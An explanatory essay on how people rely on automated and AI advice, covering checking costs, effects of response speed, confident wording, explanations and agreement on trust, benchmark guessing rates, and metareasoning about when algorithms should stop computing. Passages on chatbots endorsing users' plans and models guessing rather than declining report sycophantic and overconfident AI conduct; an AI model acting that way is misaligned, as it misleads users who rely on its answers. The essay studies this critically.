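A machine's answer lets a person finish a task without looking for evidence. Trattner gives the example of a claim that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who don't exercise regularly, when the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. An AI assistant answers that the evidence is insufficient. Someone asked whether the evidence supports the claim can copy this verdict without reading about the trial, but someone asked which change to the trial would alter the verdict has to think about whom the researchers studied. Much office and clinical work probably resembles the first task, because forms require a diagnosis or a figure but not proof that anyone checked it.

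Checking the machine also takes effort away from the task itself. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which performance was worse with a computer's help than without it, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

Time pressure makes people rely more on advice, because checking an answer takes time and accepting it takes almost none. It also leaves them with less information to check the answer against. Bainbridge wrote that operators in manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been monitoring and suddenly has to act lacks that feel for the process and decides with minimal information. She thought no operator could respond in time to failures that develop within seconds, so these required a reliable automatic response.

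It is less clear how much a deadline adds to over-reliance. In experiments by Shaw and Nave, summarised by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who consulted an AI that was wrong became less accurate and more confident. The pattern held under time pressure and when people were paid for accuracy. Relying on advice in a hurry can also be the right choice, because a person's judgement usually gets worse with less time, while the machine's answer is already available.

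### Judging an answer one could not have produced

A person with enough time and evidence may still be unable to tell whose answer is better. Bainbridge's most serious irony is that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then gives the operator the "impossible task" of checking that it does the job well. The computer weighs more factors, faster and by more exact criteria, so nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them, and the operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the company automated the decision because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the operator's view should prevail when the two disagree.

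Her argument holds where checking means repeating the machine's work, but many answers are much easier to check than to produce. The Royal Majesty's second officer could have checked the ship's position by reading it off another receiver, and anyone with a copy of the film can check what Monica drives.

Relying on a machine can also cause people to lose the knowledge they need to check its answers. Bainbridge points out that people keep a skill by using it, and that they come to understand a process by controlling it and seeing the results. The operators who monitored the automated plants of her day had learned by running plants manually, and she worried that the next generation would lack those skills. When an operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so an operator who is out of practice needs more skill than usual.

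Some recent evidence suggests the same effect with AI models. Trattner cites a randomised experiment in high-school mathematics in which students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in a later exam without it than students who had practised alone. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this. The students with the unrestricted chatbot failed to acquire a skill, whereas an expert loses one, but either way the person is less able to spot a wrong answer later.

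Trattner's theory implies that an assistant that is always right may leave its users worse at judging for themselves than one they know to be fallible, because they check the fallible one and learn from checking. Researchers could test this with tasks that force people to check, where the effect should vanish.

### Overruling the machine

Someone who finds a discrepancy may not act on it if the decision no longer feels like theirs. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied this with airline pilots in simulated flights where relying on the automation could lead them to miss a problem or follow a wrong cue. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable behaved differently from those who did not. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which covers experiments with students and commercial pilots, reports that participants who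 felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify that it was working correctly and made fewer errors.

The link between feeling responsible and checking doesn't prove that one causes the other, since a conscientious pilot will probably do both. The film experiments are better evidence because the researchers decided at random who would lose money for a wrong answer. The risk of losing money made people follow the AI less, though it isn't quite the same as feeling responsible.

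Skill also affects whether people check the machine's answer. Bainbridge notes that skilled operators know they can take over if they have to. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

In many experiments, people also favour their own view too much. In older advice research that Marcoccia and colleagues cite, people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, although averaging the two would have been more accurate. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes two experiments in which 89 people worked with seven artificial advisers and used their advice less than they could have.

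These results can be reconciled with the film experiments. A person who moves a third of the way towards the advice must have started with an estimate, but many of the film participants had no answer of their own to defend.

### Errors that nobody sees

All these steps depend on some idea of how often the machine is wrong, which users can't always get from experience. Trattner's formula assumes that the user finds out whether each answer was right. de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, analyse the case where the user finds out for only some decisions. In their mathematical model, a person supervises a machine through a long series of high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The person tries to make the best choice for each patient and never takes a risk just to test the machine.

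A biopsy shows whether the patient had the disease, and so whether the machine was right. If the doctor decides against a biopsy, whether by overruling the machine or agreeing with it, no result comes back and the doctor's opinion of the machine stays the same. The doctor's existing beliefs affect the decision to order a biopsy, so they also affect what the doctor learns about the machine.

Suppose a machine recommends biopsies for 100 patients whom the doctor would have sent home. Even if 30 of them are ill, a doctor who overrules every recommendation won't find out unless the disease shows itself later. The doctor may therefore keep overruling a machine that is better than the doctor. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that under some conditions the doctor hesitates forever, regularly overruling the machine but never ignoring it entirely. ESMT Berlin, the business school where both work, stresses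 that this can happen even if the doctor has no inherent mistrust of machines.

The same gap can produce over-trust. Suppose that 100 patients have cancer and the machine recommends biopsies for 70 of them, along with 10 healthy patients. A doctor who always follows it sees 80 results, and 70 of them show cancer, so the machine seems to be right 87.5% of the time. The doctor doesn't find out about the 30 cancers it missed, because those patients didn't have biopsies. In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model too, the person sometimes wrongly comes to believe that the machine is the better judge.

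The model contains no data from real doctors, and in practice hospitals learn of some missed cancers when patients return. But it does show that people who are neither lazy nor biased can misjudge a machine for years by doing what seems best for each patient.

### When it is reasonable not to check

A check is worth making if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost. If e is the chance that the machine is wrong, d the chance that the check catches and corrects the error, L the loss from a wrong decision and c the cost of checking, then checking pays when

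e × d × L > c

Suppose a machine is wrong in 2% of cases, and a check takes five minutes, costs £2.50 in working time and catches three out of four errors. If a wrong decision costs £100, the check prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.75 × £100 = £1.50, so it is reasonable to skip it. If a wrong decision costs £1,000, the check prevents an expected loss of £15 and is well worth making. The check breaks even when a wrong decision costs about £167.

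This ignores the chance that the person will overrule a right answer. Suppose that happens in 1% of the cases where the machine is right, and costs as much as accepting a wrong answer. Over 10,000 cases, checking corrects 150 of the machine's 200 errors but introduces 98 new ones, so the net gain is 52 correct decisions instead of 150, and the break-even point rises to about £480. If the machine's error rate falls to 0.5%, the same person corrects about 38 errors and introduces about 100. Checking then does net harm even when it is free, which illustrates Bainbridge's impossible task in numbers.

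By this standard, the officers of the Royal Majesty had no excuse. The grounding cost about $7 million, so if checking the other receiver had taken a dollar's worth of an officer's time, it would have been worthwhile even with a one-in-seven-million chance of preventing the accident. The film participants without payment are at the other extreme, since a wrong answer cost them nothing.

The calculation uses an average error rate, but a user who can recognise the doubtful answers can check only those. It also counts only the benefit to the decision at hand, whereas checking may also maintain the user's skill and show how often the machine errs. When errors are rare, estimating the error rate takes many checks. If a machine is wrong 2% of the time, a user who checks 34 answers at random has about an even chance of finding no errors. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the user would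 need about 150 checks, which would cost about £375.

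## How a machine's manner raises or lowers trust

People who don't check a machine's answer often have only the machine's manner to help them decide how far to believe it. Manner includes how quickly the machine answers, how sure it sounds, how much it explains, and whether it agrees with them. Such signs carry some information between people, since a colleague who hesitates over a figure is often unsure of it. But a machine's designer can change most of them without changing the answer, and researchers have done so to find out how each one affects trust.

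### Response time

Slow answers make people trust an algorithm less and a person more. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, ran seven studies with 1,928 people. In several of them, participants imagined a job, such as forecasting a product's sales, and received predictions from a colleague or a statistical algorithm. Some predictions came "immediately" and others "after a long pause". In the third study, participants rated the accuracy of the colleague's slow predictions at 4.85 out of 7 and the quick ones at 3.34. They rated the algorithm's slow predictions at 4.69 and its quick ones at 4.91. The effect for algorithms is small, about a seventh the size of the effect for people.

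Efendić and colleagues explain the difference by how hard the task seems. People took a delay as a sign of effort in both cases, but 81% thought that predicting sales was difficult for a person, and 79% thought it was easy for an algorithm. On this account, they assumed that a slow person was being careful and that a slow algorithm was struggling with an easy task. In two further studies, the researchers told participants that predictions based on nine or ten pieces of information were easy and that those based on only one or two were very difficult. Participants rated slow answers as more accurate when the prediction was difficult, and the researchers found no sign that this depended on whether a person or an algorithm had made it.

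In the third study, how much effort the algorithm seemed to make did not affect how accurate people thought it was. That explains why slowness doesn't help an algorithm, but not why it does harm. The researchers suggest that people may take a delay as a sign of a bug, but they haven't tested this.

In the last of the seven studies, two hundred people saw an algorithm's real predictions for twelve English football matches, each with a response time of about one to three seconds or about eleven to thirteen. They picked three predictions and earned 5p for each one that came true. Fast predictions made up 63.5% of their picks, compared with about half if they had ignored the times. The researchers had assigned the times at random, so the fast predictions were no more likely to be right. Americans, who knew less about the league than the British participants, favoured speed more, at 67.6% against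 59.3%.

In another of the studies, people rated how likely they were to drop the algorithm's prediction and ask a colleague instead. The average was 3.90 out of 7 after a slow prediction, 3.48 after a fast one and 3.54 among people who heard nothing about timing. So a slow prediction probably lowers trust more than a fast one raises it, although only 50 people were in the group without timing.

In three studies of groups made up of people and robots, participants conformed more when the others in the group decided quickly and less when they decided slowly (Lei, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Hard to Resist Quicker Decisions*, *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making*). Fast answers from people had more influence than fast answers from robots, because the people seemed more confident.

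This looks like the opposite of what Efendić and colleagues found for human advisers. A pause can suggest careful work or doubt, and which one people infer probably depends on the situation. A colleague should take some time over a difficult forecast, but someone who hesitates before agreeing with a group's answer looks unsure. In both sets of studies, machines had more influence when they answered faster.

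In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people write or give advice with the help of one AI model, whose answers began to appear after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than those who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11), and as less useful than those who waited 9 seconds. Of the participants who noticed a delay, 31% attributed it to the model thinking or processing, and 14% suspected a technical problem. The length of the wait had no detectable effect on how much people said they trusted the information.

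This fits the explanation based on difficulty if people think that writing a tactful reply to a friend is hard for a machine and forecasting sales is easy, but Tan and colleagues didn't ask whether they do. People's expectations of a pause may also have changed over six years of development, since many chatbots now show that they are "thinking" before they answer.

Users may trust a quick answer more even though the machine computed less to produce it. How speed relates to accuracy depends on what caused it. For a given question, more computing usually improves the answer, so a machine that stops early is less reliable. But if a machine spends longer on harder questions, its slow answers are the most likely to be wrong, and it makes sense to be wary of them. The user sees only the delay, which may also come from a busy server.

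### Confident wording and length

People take the confidence in an AI model's wording at face value. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, with 301 people and three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. Participants read a model's answer to a knowledge question and estimated the chance that it was right. The researchers also had the probability that the model assigned to its answer, which ordinary users don't see.

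Those hidden probabilities were fairly informative. The model's probability was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. When participants read the explanations that the models wrote by default, their confidence was higher for the right answer only 59% or 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Each model's wording left out useful information about its reliability that its probabilities contained. On the multiple-choice questions, participants mostly trusted the models too much, often expressing high confidence in models that got only about half of the selected questions right.

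In a further experiment, the researchers had the models begin with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", whatever their actual confidence. For all three models, participants believed the answer less with each step down in stated confidence. The researchers also varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations ran to about 115 words and its short ones to 34, while a third version gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence, in about 9 words. People believed answers more when the explanation was long than when it was short, and least when there was none. The data were 25 times as likely if long and short explanations differed in their effect than if they didn't. Longer explanations didn't help people spot errors. Participants' confidence favoured the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none.

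A fluent model can write 115 words in support of a wrong answer as easily as a right one, so length is a poor sign of quality. Confident wording can be a good sign, but only if it matches the model's real chance of being right. To test the effect of such a match, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to fit the model's hidden probability. In that subset, people's confidence was closer to the model's true accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, nobody in the experiment used a model with consistently reliable wording, and people who did might learn to give its expressions of uncertainty more weight.

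### Explanations that persuade

Most explanations make people accept more of a machine's answers, both right and wrong, even though an explanation should help people judge an answer by exposing bad arguments. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 people difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an argument but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from an AI model, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. They saw the answer alone or with one of four kinds of explanation. The acceptance rates for wrong answers in the table follow from the paper's accuracy figures.

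| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support so sharp a contrast, because people who saw the full reasoning made as many correct judgements as those who saw both sides. The people who saw the reasoning accepted more answers overall, so they caught fewer errors but also rejected fewer right answers. Arguments for and against are therefore preferable where accepting a wrong answer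 is worse than rejecting a right one. The groups were small, with 25 people judging about a hundred wrong answers between them, so a gap of eight points could easily be due to chance.

Summaries had the smallest effect, but they matter most in practice because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users a summary instead of the full reasoning. Even the full text may not reliably show how a model reached its answer. Palod and colleagues cite work in which models reached correct answers after producing intermediate text that made no sense to a reader.

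A machine's explanations can also lead people to give less weight to what they know and the machine doesn't. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants made decisions with an AI's advice. When they had no extra information, their final decisions agreed with the AI 88.7% of the time if it showed no reasoning and 90.7% if it showed extensive reasoning. In another phase, the researchers gave them a crucial fact, a rating of "personality fit", and told them explicitly that the AI didn't have it. Agreement fell to 77.3% without reasoning, but was 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. Participants did allow for what the AI was missing, but they agreed with it about four percentage points more often when they saw its reasoning, even though that reasoning couldn't have taken the rating into account.

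The length of the reasoning made almost no difference here, whereas longer explanations were more convincing in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. The questions in that experiment were hard for people without specialist knowledge, who may have had little to judge by except how much the model wrote.

Highlighting the important parts of a model's reasoning can help people recognise right answers, but it also makes wrong ones more persuasive, according to earlier research described in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026).

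### Agreement with the user

A machine's answer seems more credible to people when it agrees with them, and sometimes it should. Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and a machine does so 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right about 90% of the time. But if the machine only repeats what the person seems to want, the answer is still right only 70% of the time. The AI model in the charity experiment described earlier usually endorsed the user's plan, so a chatbot's agreement may be very weak evidence when it has already heard the user's opinion.

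People don't always want an adviser to agree with them, though. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children, with replies from three AI advisers. For someone who put family first, one adviser might recommend keeping the family time because being present matters, and another might recommend the same because it leaves the person free for a bigger offer later. The third might recommend the promotion because the money would help the family. Participants most often chose to consult the third kind of adviser, which shared their values but recommended the opposite decision (40% of choices, compared with roughly 30% for each of the others).

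This preference weakened when people considered using the same advisers for new tasks. The balance shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the adviser that agreed only on values towards the one that agreed on everything. People were also more reluctant to use any adviser when it would have more control. They chose no adviser 12% of the time when the task was consultation, and 38% of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf.

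Park and colleagues inferred from the questionnaire which decision a participant favoured, but someone who values family may still want the promotion. An adviser that seemed to disagree might therefore have been telling them what they hoped to hear. The dilemmas also have no correct answers, and people may choose to consult an adviser without believing its reply. The experiment still suggests that an adviser can flatter people by sharing their reasons as well as by sharing their conclusion.

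### Human likeness

A machine can resemble a person in its mistakes as well as in its voice or face. In *Social robot advisors*, Polakow, Laban and colleagues (2022) had participants make a series of decisions with two robots. One reasoned logically, and the other made errors of probability that people often make. A well-known example is the conjunction fallacy, in which people hear a description of a woman called Linda and judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. That can't be so, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In experiments the paper cites, 50% to 85% of people made this mistake when they judged alone and without payment.

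In a scenario about an art auction, participants agreed with the illogical robot significantly more often than chance. Their agreement with it was not significantly above chance in a detective story, where they weighed evidence against suspects. Both robots influenced participants, who changed their decisions in line with the robot they agreed with more. In an earlier online study by the same group, participants watched videos of two robots and sided more often with the logical one.

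Human likeness thus has no consistent effect on trust, and the setting seems to matter a good deal. Where it did help in this experiment, people preferred a robot because it shared their errors, which is a very bad reason to choose an adviser. Liking a machine is also different from trusting it. Polakow and colleagues describe one study in which people building with Lego liked a faulty robot better than a faultless one but rated the two as equally intelligent. In another study they describe, people rated a faulty robot as less trustworthy but performed the task no differently.

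### How often models guess

A confident tone does less harm if the model declines to answer when it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience*, a test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, measures this with 6,000 factual questions in six fields. The firm defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the share of questions it answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it didn't answer correctly.

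The leading models of autumn 2026 differ widely in how often they guess when they can't answer a question correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of such questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4%, according to Artificial Analysis' results. The rate also changes quickly between versions of one company's models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at the setting that lets them think longest.

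A rate of 59% means that a model guesses wrongly on 59% of the questions it fails to answer correctly, not that 59% of its answers are wrong. If two models each answer 75 questions out of 100 correctly, and the first has a rate of 59%, it gives about 15 wrong answers and declines 10 times, so 83% of the answers it gives are right. If the second has a rate of 4%, it gives one wrong answer and declines 24 times, so 99% of its answers are right. A user who switched from the second model to the first and kept the same trust would over-trust it by about 16 percentage points, though both models answer the same number of questions correctly.

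A low rate also doesn't mean that a model knows a lot. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, at 79%, and GPT-6.2 Astra comes next among the companies' models, even though it guesses so often. Users therefore need both figures, but chat windows don't show them.

### What doubt and refusal do to reliance

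People rely less on an answer when the model expresses doubt about it. Whether this improves their decisions depends on how well the doubt matches the wrong answers and on what people do instead of relying on the model. In Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, "I am not sure" lowered people's belief in an answer even though the researchers had added the phrase without regard to the model's confidence. A model that hedges everything would therefore lead users to reject some of its right answers without helping them find the wrong ones.

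An accurate warning that a model's answer is uncertain may not help a person who has nothing better to turn to. When Steyvers and colleagues matched a model's wording to its confidence, participants became better at recognising doubtful answers, but their own answers were no more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer to the same questions was right 39% of the time. They were not allowed to look anything up. A warning of uncertainty is much more useful to a doctor who can order another test or a clerk who can open the original file.

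Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the machine's accuracy but did not improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell which answers were right among those with similar scores. They also cite Bo and colleagues, who tried several ways of making people more careful with AI advice. These reduced over-reliance but did not improve appropriate reliance, presumably because people also rejected more correct advice. More specific cues seem to work better. Kim and colleagues, whom they also cite, found that sources and visible inconsistencies in an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers.

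People can even trust a model more after seeing it hesitate. *ReTrace* (2025) reports a small study of ways to display a model's reasoning. Most participants said they trusted the answer more because they understood how the model had reached it, though some became more doubtful after seeing the model repeatedly check itself and hesitate. The questions were easy to verify, so the added trust did little harm.

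A refusal removes the wrong answer altogether. If the model in the film experiments had declined to answer, people would have had no invented details to repeat. But a cautious model also withholds answers that would have been right. Artificial Analysis's overall score for the test gives zero for a refusal and subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so guessing raises a model's expected score whenever the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold is reasonable for a quiz, but someone asking about a drug dose would want a much higher one, and someone looking for ideas to check later might want a lower one.

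Developers have published rules on how their models should express confidence. The first version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public guide to how its models should behave, ranked outcomes in 2024 from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Later versions tell models to mention uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them to admit when they don't know something and to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have.

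OpenAI ranks a wrong answer below no answer, so every wrong guess GPT-6.2 Astra made on the test was worse than not answering. But a model can't know beforehand which of its guesses will be wrong, and the correct ones count as right answers. The ranking doesn't measure how much worse one outcome is than the next, so it doesn't determine how sure a model should be before it answers.

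## How machines trade decision quality for computing time

A machine can report its confidence accurately and still give a worse answer than it would have found with more time. Its designers often have little choice but to accept this, because finding the best answer would take too long. A van driver can make twenty deliveries in 20 × 19 × 18 × … × 1 different orders, or about 2.4 × 10^18. A computer that listed a billion orders a second would need about 77 years to list them all.

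A better method from 1962 finds the shortest route through each smaller group of stops and reuses those results, so that n stops take roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps. At a billion steps a second, that takes under half a second for twenty stops, about 20 days for forty and about 130,000 years for sixty. Specialised programs solve many larger real-world problems exactly, but no published method is sure to be fast on all of them.

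Deciding whether the van can finish within, say, 200 km is an NP-complete problem. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if a quick way of solving it would also give a quick way of solving every other problem in NP. The "P versus NP" question is whether any such method exists. It was still open in late November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported on rumours of unpublished AI breakthroughs.

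AI has changed part of the theory but not the practical problem. Many researchers used to assume that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem about logical formulas, grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it doesn't, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. But Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

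### Answers that lose value

The value of an answer usually falls while the machine is working on it. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. A partition hides each object until the object is fairly close to the robot, which has to classify it before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses the image, the more likely it is to be right, but a correct classification is useless once the object has gone past. The time available also varies, because objects arrive at irregular intervals and the factory may speed up the belt.

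*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) gives the example of a Mars rover choosing what to do as a sandstorm approaches. More planning normally leads to a better choice, but it uses power, and a rover that plans for too long may still be in the open when the storm arrives. The tradeoff can also arise without a deadline. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) points out that sometimes a machine can't compute the best answer, and sometimes it could but the improvement isn't worth the extra computation.

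### Algorithms that can stop early

Dean and Boddy coined the term "anytime algorithm" for procedures whose answers improve the longer they run. The computer can stop one at any moment and still get an answer, or pause it and resume it with almost no overhead. A simple anytime algorithm for the delivery van starts with any order of stops, then keeps swapping pairs of stops whenever that shortens the route. The driver can leave at any time with the best order found so far.

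The measure of a better result depends on the algorithm. Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, distinguishes certainty (how likely the result is to be correct), accuracy (how close it is to the exact answer) and specificity (how detailed it is). The difference matters to a user deciding how far to trust an answer. If a program stops early and reports only that a fault is somewhere in the power supply, the user can see that the answer is incomplete. But if it names a component, the user can't tell whether the certainty is 70% or 95% unless the program also shows the percentage.

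A performance profile is the curve of expected answer quality against computing time. Some procedures produce nothing until they finish, so their profile is flat and then jumps. Others improve steadily up to a limit. For many, each additional second improves the answer less than the one before.

The quality of a decision also depends on the quality of its input. Zilberstein describes a simulated robot with a vision program, which judged whether each spot was free or blocked, and a planner, which used the resulting map to find a path. The planner needed a separate profile for each level of map quality, since a plan based on a wrong map may be poor however long the planner runs. The planner found paths about 10% longer than the best in about 30% of the time that a standard search took.

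Profiles are usually averages over many problems, so a planner that reaches 90% of the best possible quality within two seconds on average may do far worse on difficult maps.

Zilberstein distinguishes contract algorithms, which must be given their running time in advance, from interruptible algorithms, which can be stopped without warning. A contract algorithm given ten minutes might use the first six to prepare tables that it needs for the last four, so if someone stops it after five minutes, it may have no useful answer. Contract algorithms are easier to build, and they work well when the designer can predict how the value of an answer will change. Zilberstein lists intensive care, share trading and highway driving as settings that need interruptible algorithms.

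A designer can turn a contract algorithm into an interruptible one by running it repeatedly, doubling the time for each run. Suppose the runs last 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. If someone stops the program after 14.9 seconds, the 8-second run hasn't finished, so the best available answer comes from the 4-second run. The program has taken almost four times as long as a contract algorithm would have needed for the same answer, and the ratio never exceeds four. In a fault-finding system that Zilberstein describes, the slowdown was a factor of about two.

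### When to stop

Metareasoning is reasoning about reasoning, and here it means deciding when to stop computing and act. Sung, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2021), in *Learning When to Quit*, studied this decision for robots that plan a path around obstacles. They score each possible stopping point by its utility,

U = wq − (1 − w)t

where q is the quality of the current path and t is the time spent. Both run from 0 to 1. The first path the planner finds has quality 0 and the shortest possible path has quality 1, while t = 1 is the time limit. The weight w, which the user or designer sets, expresses how much quality matters compared with time.

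Suppose quality follows a profile with diminishing returns, q = 1 − e^(−5t). The gain from a little more computing is then 5w × e^(−5t) per unit of time, and the cost is 1 − w. It pays to continue until the two are equal, which happens at

t = (1/5) × ln(5w / (1 − w))

| Weight on quality, w | Best stopping time, t | Quality at that time, q | Utility at that time | Utility if the planner runs to the limit |
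|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.004 | −0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.24 | −0.003 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.894 | 0.894 |

If w is below one sixth, the robot should take the first path it finds. At w = 0.5, it should stop after about a third of the available time. Using all the available time would raise quality from 0.80 to 0.99, but the delay would make the overall result slightly worse than taking the first path.

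At w = 0.5, the robot therefore gives up 20% of quality by design. If the first path is 150 metres long and the shortest is 100, a quality of 0.80 means a path of 110 metres. The same choice could be much more serious if q were the probability that a diagnosis is correct, because the designer would then have accepted one wrong diagnosis in five.

The weight also has to suit the person who uses the answer. If a designer sets w at 0.5 and a user would have chosen 0.8, the user gets an answer with a quality of 0.80 when they would have been willing to wait for 0.95. An AI model's reasoning-effort setting, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, involves a similar choice, and people often leave that choice to the developer.

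Zilberstein proves that a simple stopping rule is the best one when each step of computation is expected to add less than the one before and the loss from each further delay never shrinks. Before each small step, the machine compares the expected gain with the loss from the delay, and it stops once the step isn't worthwhile. Under these conditions, no later step can be worthwhile either, so the machine has no reason to look further ahead.

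### When progress comes in jumps

That argument fails if progress can stall and then resume. Sung, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez give the example of an L-shaped robot that has to get past a wall with a narrow gap in the middle and a wide passage at the top. The planner tries random movements, so it tends to find the longer route through the wide passage first. Later it may find a path through the gap, and the path length suddenly drops.

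The researchers ran the planner 20 times with the same start and goal. The performance profiles varied widely, and the jump came at different times. The planner can also find the gap first, or fail to find it before time runs out.

Suppose quality reaches 0.4 at t = 0.1 with the detour, stays there, and jumps to 0.9 at t = 0.5 when the planner finds the gap. With w = 0.8, stopping at t = 0.1 gives a utility of 0.30, and waiting for the jump gives 0.62. But if the machine makes its forecast by extending the curve so far, it will predict no further improvement and stop too soon. The robot then takes the detour, although more planning would have found a much shorter path.

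Sung and colleagues concluded that a planner can't forecast such jumps from the current run alone, so they had programs learn from 4,500 earlier ones. They then tested several stopping rules on 500 new runs. For the planner in the wall example, the average utilities were:

| Stopping rule | w = 0.8 | w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect hindsight | 0.677 | 0.096 |
| Neural network trained on whole profiles | 0.670 | 0.074 |
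| Stop at a fixed time | 0.575 | 0.072 |
| Stop at a fixed quality | 0.634 | −0.283 |

The neural network came very close to the results of stopping with perfect hindsight when quality mattered most, but it was barely better than stopping at a fixed time when time mattered most, probably because the best policy was then usually to stop almost at once. Waiting for a fixed quality was by far the worst rule in that case, since a planner that hasn't reached the target keeps running, however harmful the delay.

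These results come from simulations in which the new problems resembled the old ones. A robot that learned in warehouses when to stop planning might stop at the wrong time in a hospital. The method also needs an estimate of the shortest possible path to calculate how much the current path could still improve. In one set of environments, average utility was 0.63 when the planner had the true shortest length, 0.58 when a neural network estimated it from a map, and 0.39 when the planner used the straight-line distance. The straight-line distance was much shorter than the true shortest path, so the planner probably kept searching for improvements that didn't exist.

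### Dividing time among several tasks

Most systems have more than one thing to compute. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, imagine a newspaper company that receives its orders at midnight and has to plan delivery routes in three cities by 5am. The company knows each city's performance profile perfectly. With five hours of computing, it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 units by spending all of them on the third city, which it should ignore if it has only five.

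Giving each slice of time to the city where it would save most is a fast rule, and Dean and Boddy showed that a rule of this kind is close to optimal when returns always diminish. It fails here because computing for the third city produces savings only after a long time. Conitzer and Sandholm note that such delays are common in practice. Many algorithms have a set-up phase with no visible progress, and others stall until they switch to a different way of searching.

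Without diminishing returns from extra computing time, deciding how to divide the time is itself NP-complete. Conitzer and Sandholm proved this only in the weak sense, meaning that the problem may be hard only when the numbers involved are very large. With three cities and 300 minutes, there are about 45,000 ways to split the time into whole minutes, and a computer can try them all in an instant.

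Dividing computing time among components is harder when some depend on the results of others. In one of Zilberstein's examples, a speech recogniser classifies the speaker's sex and accent, uses the result to suggest several possible sentences, then checks which of them makes sense. Zilberstein proves that dividing time among many such components is strongly NP-complete, which means that it remains NP-complete even when all the numbers in the problem are small. Rounding the time to whole minutes therefore doesn't make it easy. The proof relies on a version of a well-known packing problem in which some items can go into the bag only if certain others are already there, much as one component may need the results of another.

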